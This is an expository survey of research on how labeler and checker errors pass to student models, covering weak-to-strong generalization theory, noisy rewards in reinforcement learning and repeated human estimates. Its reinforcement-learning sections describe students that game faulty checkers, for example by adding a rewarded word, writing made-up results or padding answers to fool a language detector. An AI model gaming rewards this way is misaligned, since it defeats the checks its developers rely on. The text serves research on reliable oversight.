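Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions this disagreement measures how much the student improves on its labeler. They study labels that are numbers, with error measured as the average squared distance from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the labeler's, and their main theorem is:

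student's error ≤ labeler's error − misfit

The theorem assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the labels and that the truth is among the functions it could learn. The set of those functions must also be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A student that trains only the last linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition.

The proof is geometric. If the student's best-fit answers are moved slightly toward the truth, convexity guarantees that the student could have learned the new answers too, so they cannot be closer to the labels than the best fit is. The directions from the student to the truth and from the student to the labels are therefore at least 90 degrees apart. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the squared distance from the student to the truth plus the squared distance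 from the student to the labels. For a linear student that can represent the truth, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

In the theorem the labeler is a fixed function, but the same geometry works if its answers vary, because a student that sees only the item cannot follow changes from one asking to the next. With yes/no labels scored 1 and 0 and unlimited data, the labelers come out like this:

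| Labeler | Labeler's error | Half the repeat disagreement | Misfit | Student's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| B, errors with a pattern | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B, errors without a pattern | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| C, stable errors with a pattern | 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.111 |

A's student always ranks the right answer first, but it has a squared error of 0.04 because it learns to give that answer a probability of only 0.8. The misfit contains all of the labeler's random error plus any stable answers that the student does not reproduce. Subtracting half the repeat disagreement from the misfit leaves the stable part, which is 0.16 for the patternless version of B and zero for the others.

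A second theorem adds slack to the bound to cover cases where data are limited or the truth lies slightly outside what the student can learn. The slack from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit on simulated tasks and closely tracked it on three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility. They suggest choosing the labeler whose error minus the misfit is smallest. On one molecular dataset, this rule picked the best of eight students, but the difference underestimated every student's error by 0.04 to 0.17. The actual errors were between 1.07 and 1.24.

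A student's disagreement with its labeler is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. Otherwise, misfit can measure damage. When the better model labeled items for the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when both models were pretrained on little data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation.

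Without the theorem's conditions, one can guarantee much less. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a bound that requires neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth:

student's error ≤ (√labeler's error + √misfit)²

With a labeler error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.16, this allows a student error of up to 0.72, compared with 0.04 under the theorem's conditions.

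Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cover classification, which Charikar and colleagues do not. They find that a student improves when it cannot fit the labeler's mistakes without making additional errors. Roughly, this happens if the examples the labeler gets wrong have many correctly labeled neighbors and the student treats neighbors alike, so that copying a wrong label would make it mislabel several neighbors too. They also show that such neighborhood properties can be checked on finite data. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes recent theory similarly: students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction.

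### Learning the average of many labelers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the requirements that the student's set of functions be convex and contain the truth. They measure error with Bregman divergences, a family built from convex functions. For a convex function *φ*, the divergence is the gap at *x* between *φ* and its tangent at *y*:

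*D*(*x*, *y*) = *φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*y*) − ∇*φ*(*y*) · (*x* − *y*)

With *φ*(*x*) = *x*², this is the squared error (*x* − *y*)². Another choice of *φ* gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that the student cannot affect.

Xu and colleagues treat the labeler as one draw from the many labelers that different training data could have produced. They average these labelers' answers, weighting each labeler by how likely it is to have been a given student's labeler, and call the result the "posterior mean" teacher. If the student's answers match this average, the student's expected gain equals the expected misfit. Otherwise, the gain is at least the misfit minus a residual, which for squared error is twice the student's root-mean-square error times its root-mean-square distance from the average. The reason is much the same as for a vote, in that averaging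 removes each labeler's quirks but keeps the errors that all the labelers share.

Xu and colleagues average over labelers that learned from different data, while asking one labeler again approximates an average over the variation in its own answers. A trained model that always gives the same answers has a repeat agreement of 1.00, so all its quirks count as systematic error. In this theory, a student can still avoid learning them.

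*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple model that fits a linear rule to random features with a penalty on large weights. The student's error can fall faster with more data than the labeler's, whether bias or variance dominates. In some cases the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the labeler's does not shrink at all with more data. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a student can filter out only the errors that vary between askings.

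In Xu and colleagues' worked example, a student with one labeler can approach the average of many because it has too few labels to determine its labeler's weights. The labeler is a linear function of *d* inputs, and its weights vary around their mean with variance *B*. For a very large student with *n* labels, where *n* is less than *d*, the misfit approaches *B*(1 − *n*/*d*). With half as many labels as inputs, the student leaves out half of the labeler's variation. However, the total size of the mean weights stays bounded as the number of inputs grows, so the labelers' shared signal becomes negligible compared with their variation. The example therefore shows how a student can avoid learning noise, but it provides little evidence about whether the student would keep a useful signal.

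Xu and colleagues trained several labelers on separate data and averaged their predictions. On Amazon reviews, students trained on the average had a lower test loss than students trained on a single labeler. This alone is weak evidence that an ordinary student learns the average by itself, because the averaged labels were probably better. Larger students trained on one labeler came closer to those trained on the average, which is stronger evidence.

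They also tested labels that barely favor one answer, at the extreme changing a yes from 1 to 0.5005 and a no from 0 to 0.4995. With unlimited data and perfect training, the student's top choices would stay the same. In the tests, accuracy fell rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy because the training signal was so weak, but a reversed form of cross-entropy kept accuracy high.

### Transmitted error

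Li and Cai calculate exactly which part of the labeler's error reaches the student. In their main case, the student fits the labels by least squares on fixed features. The labeler's error *e* splits into a part *Pe* that the student can reproduce from its features and a remainder *Qe* that is uncorrelated with anything it can represent. Writing ‖·‖² for the average square over all items:

labeler's error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

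student's error = *A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

*A* is the error the student would have even if it were trained on true labels, because its features may not fully capture them. The student inherits *Pe* in full, avoids *Qe* and adds *A*. It beats its labeler only if ‖*Qe*‖² is larger than *A*.

In their numerical example, *A* is 2 and the labeler's error of 5 has a component of size 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The student can represent only one of these directions. Its error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it represents the direction of the smaller component, and 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the labeler's, if it represents the direction of the larger one.

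The formula also explains Charikar and colleagues' swapped models. When the labels are nearly perfect, *e* is close to zero, so the student's extra error and the misfit both roughly equal *A*.

Random error mostly ends up in *Qe* if the student has enough labels. By a standard result for least squares, a student with *k* adjustable weights fits about *k*/*n* of the random variance in *n* labels. A's variance is 0.16, so a student with 300 weights and 13,000 labels would fit a variance of only about 0.004. With 300 labels, it would fit the full 0.16 by memorizing the labels. A stable error without any pattern behaves the same way.

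Real students often stop training before they reach the best fit, so they absorb only a fraction of each error. Suppose a linear student closes 10% of the remaining gap to the labels per training step in one direction and 1% per step in another. After 20 steps, it has absorbed 88% of the labeler's error in the fast direction but only 18% in the slow one. After 300 steps, it has absorbed 95% of the error in the slow direction. If the truth lies mostly in fast directions and the labeler's mistakes in slow ones, the student will improve at first and then get worse. This may be why Burns and colleagues often saw their students improve and then get worse, although they trained entire networks, which may not behave like linear models.

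Partial learning can even make a wrong label better than a true one. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the truth is 1 and the student always predicts half the label's value. The student predicts 0.5 if it learns from the true label, but 1 if it learns from a labeler that always answers 2.

### The quantity that requires anchor labels

Li and Cai's proof that unlabeled data cannot settle a labeler's value comes down to one missing number. Let *q* be the part of the labeler's answers that the student does not reproduce. For a least-squares student:

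gain = average of *q*² − 2 × average of (truth × *q*)

The first term is the misfit, which anyone can compute. The second depends on whether *q* is an error, which the student benefits from dropping, or a correct part of the answer that the student cannot express. In their two worlds, *q* is a coin flip worth +1 or −1. The labeler and the student give the same answers in both worlds, but the truth contains the coin flip in one and its negative in the other, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

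Anchor labels supply the missing average, which is the mean of each item's true label multiplied by its *q*. If the two worlds in this example are the only possible ones, one anchor is enough to tell them apart, because the product is always positive in one and always negative in the other. In general, the number of anchors needed depends on how noisy the products are and how far the gain is from zero. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting the sign of every gain right with 90% probability took about 175 anchors when there were 2 unrelated labelers and 749 when there were 256.

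Asking again settles another part of the question without anchors. The scatter in a labeler's answers to an item has nothing to do with the truth about it, so its average product with the truth is zero. If *q* covers only the stable answers that the student does not reproduce, then with unlimited data:

gain = variance + average of *q*² − 2 × average of (truth × *q*)

So half of the repeat disagreement counts fully toward the gain. A team needs anchors only to find out whether the rest adds to the gain or cancels it.

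These formulas assume that the student's answers depend linearly on its labels, so that doubling every label doubles every answer. Training a last layer on fixed features meets this assumption, but fine-tuning a whole language model does not, unless its weights change so little that the model is nearly linear. Choosing a different stopping time for each labeler also breaks the assumption. Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data.

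Another limitation is that squared error does not measure accuracy. A's student gets every top choice right and has a squared error of 0.04, the same as a student that is completely certain about every item and wrong on 4% of them.

### Labelers and students with similar mistakes

If students absorb the errors they can easily represent, they should gain less from labelers whose mistakes resemble their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests this with 12 pairs of labeler and student on 15 language tasks. It measures their similarity before the student's training as agreement beyond chance:

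similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions agree on 68% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a similarity of 0.5. The study's version uses the models' probabilities rather than only their top choices.

Similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, as the theory would predict. But the study measures gain relative to the student's accuracy before training, which was 4.1 points below the labeler's on average. A student may gain more from a labeler that is further ahead of it, however similar the two are. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was only −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. The researchers point out that they have not shown causation, because they had no way to make a model less similar without harming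 its abilities.

Their breakdown of the students' answers is closer to what the theory describes. They looked at questions that the labeler got wrong but the same student model got right when trained on true answers. Students trained on the labeler's answers got 71.9% of these right, so they repeated about 28% of the errors they could have avoided. On questions that the labeler got right but the student trained on true answers got wrong, students trained on the labeler's answers were right 42.2% of the time. Labels can therefore also pass on knowledge the student would otherwise lack, and a student that ignored its labeler whenever the two disagreed would lose that knowledge.

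*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives theoretical support for the role of similarity. It studies misleading features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data, as the background of a photograph might. It separates the errors these features cause from those caused by label noise, and finds that a student learns fewer such features from a labeler that represents them differently.

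### Confident errors where the labeler is unsure

Osooli and colleagues study errors that the student did not simply copy from the labeler. Their measure, "blind-spot deception", is the share of all the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong while the labeler is close to undecided. It leaves out cases in which both models are confidently wrong, and the name does not imply any intent to deceive.

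The experiments used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train the labelers and students, in all four combinations, on two datasets of human preferences. The share of blind-spot errors ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across the eight settings. This share had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the variance of the student's confidence. Its rank correlation with how closely the student's confidence followed the labeler's was only 0.60, which is not statistically significant with eight settings.

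The stronger correlation is partly built into the measure. To count as confidently wrong, a student has to give the preferred answer a confidence below 0.25. In the setting with the smallest variance, the standard deviation of the student's confidence was only about 0.12, so few answers could be that far from 0.5. Variance only partly explains the blind-spot share, however. On one dataset, the share was 7.3% in the setting with the largest variance and 16.2% in another with less variance.

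These errors are hard to explain with theories about how a student fits its labels. If the labeler is undecided and data are plentiful, a student that fits the label frequencies should be undecided too. Something else must have made the student confident, such as a few unrepresentative labels, a pattern from other items or the training method itself. The results offer some support for the training method as a cause. For both kinds of labeler and on both datasets, students trained with reinforcement learning had a larger share of blind-spot errors than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

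## Random and systematic reward errors in reinforcement learning

The students so far learned from labels on a fixed list of items. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers. It typically writes a small group of answers to each question, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward, often just 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average. When the checker compares answers with an answer key or runs a program on tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker is the labeler here, and the student influences what it has to label. If the checker wrongly rewards some rare kind of answer, the student will write more answers of that kind, and the checker will make that error more often.

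### Ten answers and three checkers

Suppose a student writes ten answers to a question. Three are correct, six are wrong in ordinary ways, and one is wrong but contains a certain phrase. The first checker is perfect, the second flips each verdict with a chance of 20%, and the third is right except that it accepts anything containing the phrase. The average advantages are:

| Answers | Perfect checker | Random flips | Accepts the phrase |
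| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 correct | +0.70 | +0.42 | +0.60 |
| 1 wrong, with the phrase | −0.30 | −0.18 | +0.60 |
| 6 wrong, without it | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.40 |

On average, random flips shrink every advantage to 60% of its proper size without changing its sign. A wrong answer is sometimes rewarded by chance, but over many groups correct answers earn more reward. The third checker makes only half as many errors, but it rewards the same kind of wrong answer every time, as much as it rewards correct answers.

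The figure of 60% is one minus the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards) minus the false negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this quantity *J*. They analyze GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero when *J* is positive, stays constant when *J* is zero and grows when *J* is negative. As long as *J* is positive, noise therefore changes the speed of learning but not the final result, and a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. In their experiments, which trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code, the direction of learning also changed at a *J* of zero.

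*J* is a poor measure of the third checker, however. That checker accepts one of the seven wrong answers, so its *J* is 0.86, compared with 0.60 for the random flips. But *J* weights all wrong answers equally. As the ordinary wrong answers disappear, the ones with the phrase make up a growing share of the wrong answers, and *J* falls toward zero although the checker has not changed.

### Delay, plateau and collapse on an arithmetic task

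In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built both random and systematic errors into a checker and trained student models on its rewards. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so a program could always determine the true answer. The students, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, both started with about 20% of answers correct and reached roughly 90% with an error-free checker. At each of 500 steps, the student wrote four answers to each of 64 questions, and no question came up twice.

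Their random errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, while their systematic errors depend on some other property of the question or answer. In the main experiments, a systematic error occurs every time the property is present, so asking a second time would produce the same error.

The random errors affected 20% or 50% of either the correct or the wrong answers. One group of systematic errors rejected correct answers because of their format. Another accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, and a third accepted any answer that contained a particular word. After training, the students had these accuracies on 500 new questions:

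| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, 20% / 50% | 84.0% / 82.2% | 89.7% / 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, 20% / 50% | 85.3% / 84.1% | 89.2% / 80.0% |
| Rejects by format, two versions | 85.2% / 85.1% | 93.0% / 84.6% |
| Accepts near misses, wide / narrow margin | 66.9% / 69.2% | 50.8% / 54.3% |
| Accepts a word, first example | 64.3% | 54.3% |
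| Accepts a word, second example | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. But a delay can lower the final score when training stops after a fixed number of steps. OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it was rewarding almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The student's accuracy leveled off because when all four answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from them.

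The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With the first word, the students mostly kept reasoning normally and added the word, while with the second they presented made-up results instead of calculating. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers with a given feature. They then repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. Two of them each appeared in about 12% of the untrained student's answers, but the student ended at 68% accuracy with the phrase that had a positive conditional advantage and at 2% with the one that had a negative conditional advantage. A third phrase had a conditional advantage about as negative but was only half as common. It did almost no harm, because the student stopped using it before the false rewards could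 make it spread.

The checker's error rate at the start of training did not always predict how well the students did. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true number, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the students did worse. Presumably, errors on one side train the student to overestimate or underestimate because there are no errors on the other side to balance them out.

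The same error can also affect one student and not another. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote the second word, so the loophole had no effect on it. But near misses made this model collapse at almost every margin tested.

The main pattern held across three repetitions, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter student. But the task is simple, and the researchers designed the errors by hand. Real checkers may have several faults at once, some hard for a student to find.

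### The same loophole, open half the time

In a further experiment, Egashira and colleagues kept the systematic false positives but made each occur only some of the time. Accepting the second word 80% of the time delayed training severely but no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the students did not exploit the word at all, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

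The ten-answer example suggests why. If the checker accepts the phrase half the time, the answer containing it earns 0.5 on average. The group average is 0.35, so that answer has an advantage of +0.15, compared with +0.65 for a correct one. Once correct answers become common enough to push the group average above 0.5, the phrase becomes a disadvantage. With an acceptance rate of 80%, the average must pass 0.8 first, and by then the phrase may already appear in most answers.

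This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying repeatability alone, but lowering the rate also reduces the number of errors. No question came up twice, so a checker that accepted a fixed but unpredictable half of these answers would have had the same effect on the student. As with supervised students, the effect of an error depends on whether the student can predict it.

### False positives and false negatives

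A student can often work around a systematic false negative. If the checker rejects correct answers in one format, the student earns more reward by writing correct answers in another, and it keeps getting better at the task. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to pad its answers with repeated words that made the language detector misclassify them. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. But if the checker rejects every correct answer on a topic, the student learns nothing about that topic. With a systematic false positive, the student can earn the full reward without solving the problem.

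For random errors, the asymmetry is weaker and less consistent. At a 50% error rate, false negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives did, but false positives hurt Qwen more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October review of 58 studies, cites coding experiments by Rad and colleagues. At a *J* of 0.3, students scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Yet Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that false negatives slow the last stage of learning more than false positives do. When nearly all answers are correct, almost all the remaining errors are false negatives, and after *t* steps the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*².

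Real checkers tend to make one kind of error more than the other. On one mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Replacing rules with a language model can therefore trade a fairly harmless error for a dangerous one, if the student can learn what triggers the false positives.

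### Noise redrawn at each encounter

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a much more reassuring result in April 2026. Their students wrote Python programs for 374 short problems, with three tests per problem and 16 programs in each group. The researchers flipped test results at random and drew new flips each time a problem came up. They compared four noise structures, which differ in how many results flip together. With Qwen3 8B as the student and a flip rate of 10%, the final scores on 90 other problems were:

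| What flips together | Final score |
| --- | --- |
| No flips | 0.884 |
| All tests for all 16 programs | 0.883 |
| One test for all 16 programs | 0.881 |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 |
| One test for one program | 0.852 |

The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a penalty for answers without a proper code block. The last three rows come from only two runs each, so the exact differences are uncertain.

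The coarsest noise, which flips every result in a group together, did the least harm. When it flips a group, every advantage changes sign. With a flip chance of *p*, the average advantage is therefore (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* times the clean one, or 80% of it when *p* is 0.1. Flipping each program's result separately changes which programs look better within the group, and because the algorithm rescales each group's rewards, this damage does not average out as simply.

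An error that affects a whole group is still random here, because flips are drawn again each time a problem comes up. At 48 problems per step, each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps. The chance that a problem's rewards are reversed in most of those 33 appearances is below 0.01% at a flip rate of 20%, 0.8% at 30% and 12% at 40%. If the flips were fixed instead, a rate of 20% would reverse the rewards for the same fifth of the problems every time.

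The measured losses follow a similar pattern. Averaged over two late checks, the score was below that of the clean runs by 0.6 points at a flip rate of 20%, 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible even at that rate.

Plesner and colleagues point out that these experiments do not cover a checker's lasting blind spots. They also tried two language models as checkers at a sampling temperature of zero, so the errors were not drawn at random each time. The student's best score was 0.871 with the larger model. With the smaller one, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the checker's rewards kept rising. Each checker had only one training run, and the two differed in both the rate and the pattern of their errors.

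### Wrong answers fixed in the answer key

A month earlier, Zhu and Kang (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They objected that random flips are a poor model of practice, where checkers usually follow fixed rules, and studied wrong entries in the answer key instead. Each time the question comes up, such an entry makes the checker reject the correct answer and reward the same wrong one.

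Zhu and Kang started with mathematics problems that Shao and colleagues had paired with wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At least 16% of these answers were actually correct, which helps to explain why earlier training on supposedly all-wrong data had gone so well. Zhu and Kang removed them and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems with their wrong answers. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on true answers, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. The drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

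The wrong answers were easy for the student to reproduce because they came from the same model. During training, the student's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the true ones, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens mistakes the student already tends to make.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong entry in the answer key "active" if the student sometimes gives that answer, because only then can the student earn a reward for it. If the student never gives it, the entry is "inactive" and every answer the student gives to that question earns zero. Inactive entries don't reward wrong answers, but they waste training. When 50% of the entries for 800 problems were inactive, the student averaged 36.1% on six mathematics tests,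 compared with 44.5% when 10% were inactive.

Yang and colleagues also found that, early in training, accuracy on questions with wrong entries rose about as fast as on the others, then fell behind. Burns and colleagues saw a similar early gain in supervised students. But Yang and colleagues took their active entries from the student's own wrong answers during training, so these experiments did not test a key fixed in advance.

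Zhu and Kang also studied errors made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on corrected ones. Nobody asked the annotators again, so some of these errors may have been slips that they would not have repeated. Once in the dataset, however, a slip is as permanent as an error caused by a misconception. The models were trained on the examples ten times, and any wrong query was the same each time.

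### How far this explains the opposite headlines

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to different kinds of noise. One study used random flips, and the other used wrong answers that follow the student's own mistakes. This explanation is convincing, but the studies also differed in whether the errors were fixed. The flips were redrawn, while the wrong answers stayed the same. None of these experiments trained the same student on the same errors, once fixed and once redrawn, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from each difference.

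Noise can do harm even when it is redrawn. At a rate of 10%, separate flips for each test lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' student by about 3 points. That is twice the drop from the same share of fixed wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's experiments, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. A flip is also a harsher error than a wrong key because it can reward every wrong answer in a group, while a wrong key rewards just one. At a rate of 50%, whole-group flips brought the average late score down to 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487. With half the answer key wrong, Zhu and Kang's students were only a few points behind those trained with a correct key.

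The headlines also reflect different error rates. "Good enough" describes redrawn noise of up to about 30%, while "destructive" is based mostly on results from an answer key with no correct answers.

Random errors can lower final performance too. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered it by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those students had a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, which discourages a student from moving far from its starting point. Training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the penalty. Noise weakens the pull of the rewards but not the penalty, so the student settles closer to where it began, and longer training may not close the gap. Part of the loss may have had another cause, because restoring a standard limit on the size of updates raised the noisy results by about 6 points. Some students are also more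 sensitive to noise. In a study by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although its *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

### Why calling the checker again is no test

A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so its repeat agreement is 1.00, like labeler B's, however many errors it makes. In the main arithmetic experiments, repeated calls could not have distinguished the format rule that lowered Qwen's score by half a point from the word that lowered it to 0.6%.

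One can learn more by changing the answer in ways that should not affect the verdict. In a 2026 audit summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Xin gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers correct answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Rewriting correct answers exposes false negatives, but finding false positives requires submitting answers known to be wrong. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the true number was 10,000 or more.

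These tests also need to be repeated during training, on the answers the student is writing at that point. For one loophole in the arithmetic task, a test before training would have found few errors, because the untrained students seldom wrote the word that triggered them.

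## People asked again: number estimates and fingerprint comparisons

Unlike a rule-based checker, which always gives the same answer, people often change their answers when asked again. Psychologists have measured how often by asking the same person to estimate the same number more than once, and forensic scientists have sent examiners fingerprints that the examiners had already compared. The right answers are known in these studies, so we can estimate how much of the error is random and how much is systematic.

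### Two guesses from one person

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked all eight again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 psychology students after registering their plan in advance. They confirmed the effect both with and without the delay. The mean squared errors, in squared percentage points, were:

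| | First guess | Second guess | Mean of the two | Stable share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 | 70% |
| Original, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 | 55% |
| Replication, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 | 80% |
| Replication, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 | 69% |

The last column follows from the other three. If the two guesses miss the truth by *e*₁ and *e*₂, their mean has a squared error of (*e*₁² + *e*₂² + 2*e*₁*e*₂)/4. The average of *e*₁*e*₂ is therefore twice the average squared error of the mean minus that of a single guess. If the askings are independent, this is the squared bias. For the replication without a delay, it is 2 × 541 − 602 = 480, or 80% of 602. This stable share is the numerical counterpart of the error repetition rate for yes/no labels.

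Steegen and colleagues list two other experiments in which people answered again without a delay. The stable shares were 81% and 86%, so people who answer again immediately repeat most of their error.

The delay lowered the stable share by 15 points in the original and 11 in the replication, as one would expect if people who answer again immediately remember their first guess and stay close to it. Steegen and colleagues call the evidence on the delay mixed. In the original, the delay significantly increased the gain from averaging only when the average was compared with the first guess, and in the replication only when it was compared with the second. The stable share uses both guesses, so it doesn't require choosing one for comparison. But the replication's two groups differed in more than the delay, since one took the test in a laboratory for course credit and the other took it online for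 a chance to win cinema tickets.

A bigger problem is that the experimenters asked for a second, *different* guess. People who would have repeated their first number had to change it, which makes their error look more random than it is. This requirement may also explain why second guesses were less accurate than first guesses in every group.

How much a second estimate helps depends on how it is requested. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which some participants gave their best estimate twice. Averaging the two improved accuracy by only 0.3%. Other participants had to think of reasons why their first estimate might be wrong before giving the second, and averaging improved their accuracy by 4.1%. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, used Vul and Pashler's eight questions. In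 a group given no special instructions, averaging lowered squared error by about 16 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Another group was asked to estimate how people in general would answer the second time, and averaging lowered its squared error by about 53 points.

An error that returns when a person is simply asked again can therefore shrink when they approach the question differently. This is useful for getting better answers, but a guess about public opinion answers a different question, so its distance from the first guess does not estimate random error.

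### Error and the number of guesses averaged

With more than two guesses per person, one can plot the error against *t*, the number of guesses averaged:

error(*t*) = *a*/*t* + *b*

In *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, Rauhut and Lorenz (2011) derive this curve by splitting the error into variance and squared bias. Averaging *t* independent guesses divides their variance by *t* and leaves their squared bias unchanged, so *a* is the random part of the error and *b* is the systematic part. A single guess has an error of *a* + *b*, and the stable share is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

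Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, fitted the curve to estimates of how many asterisks were on a screen. Their 63 online participants saw each display for two seconds. There were six possible numbers between 50 and 100, and each came up ten times, with the asterisks in new positions. In a second experiment, 62 other people first did 12 practice trials and learned the right answer after each. The errors below are squared fractions of the true number, so missing by 10% counts as 0.01:

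| Whose guesses | *a* | *b* | One guess | Mean of ten | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One untrained person | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| Different untrained people | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.145 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| One trained person | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.0215 | 0.021 |
| Different trained people | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.0054 | 0.003 |

The stable share is 64% (0.09/0.14) for one untrained person and 81% (0.021/0.026) for one trained person. The trained group was much more accurate, with a typical error of about 16% instead of 37%, but its members gained almost nothing from averaging their own guesses.

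Averaging across people works better because it also removes errors that are stable in one person but differ between people. The difference between the two values of *b* shows how large these personal errors are. Without training, 0.045 of one person's stable error was common to everyone and 0.045 was personal. With training, 0.003 was common and 0.018 was personal. The random part was ten times smaller in the trained group and the common part 15 times smaller, but the personal part was only 2.5 times smaller. Most of the trained group's remaining error was therefore error that another trained person would not share.

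Without training, an unlimited number of guesses from one person is as good as one guess each from about 2.2 people, but with training, that figure drops to about 1.3 people.

The asterisks changed position each time, so an error caused by a particular arrangement counts as random here, even though it might well have recurred if the participant had seen the same picture again. Someone who labels a fixed set of images could therefore have a higher stable share of error than these participants did.

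### Guesses that drift or depend on each other

The curve assumes that later guesses are independent of earlier ones and equally accurate. Rauhut and Lorenz tested this with 144 participants in Zurich, who gave five guesses in a row to questions about Switzerland and earned money for accuracy. Overall, *a* was 0.88 and *b* was 3.11 on a logarithmic scale, so the stable share was 78%. Averaging an unlimited number of one person's guesses would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.3 people.

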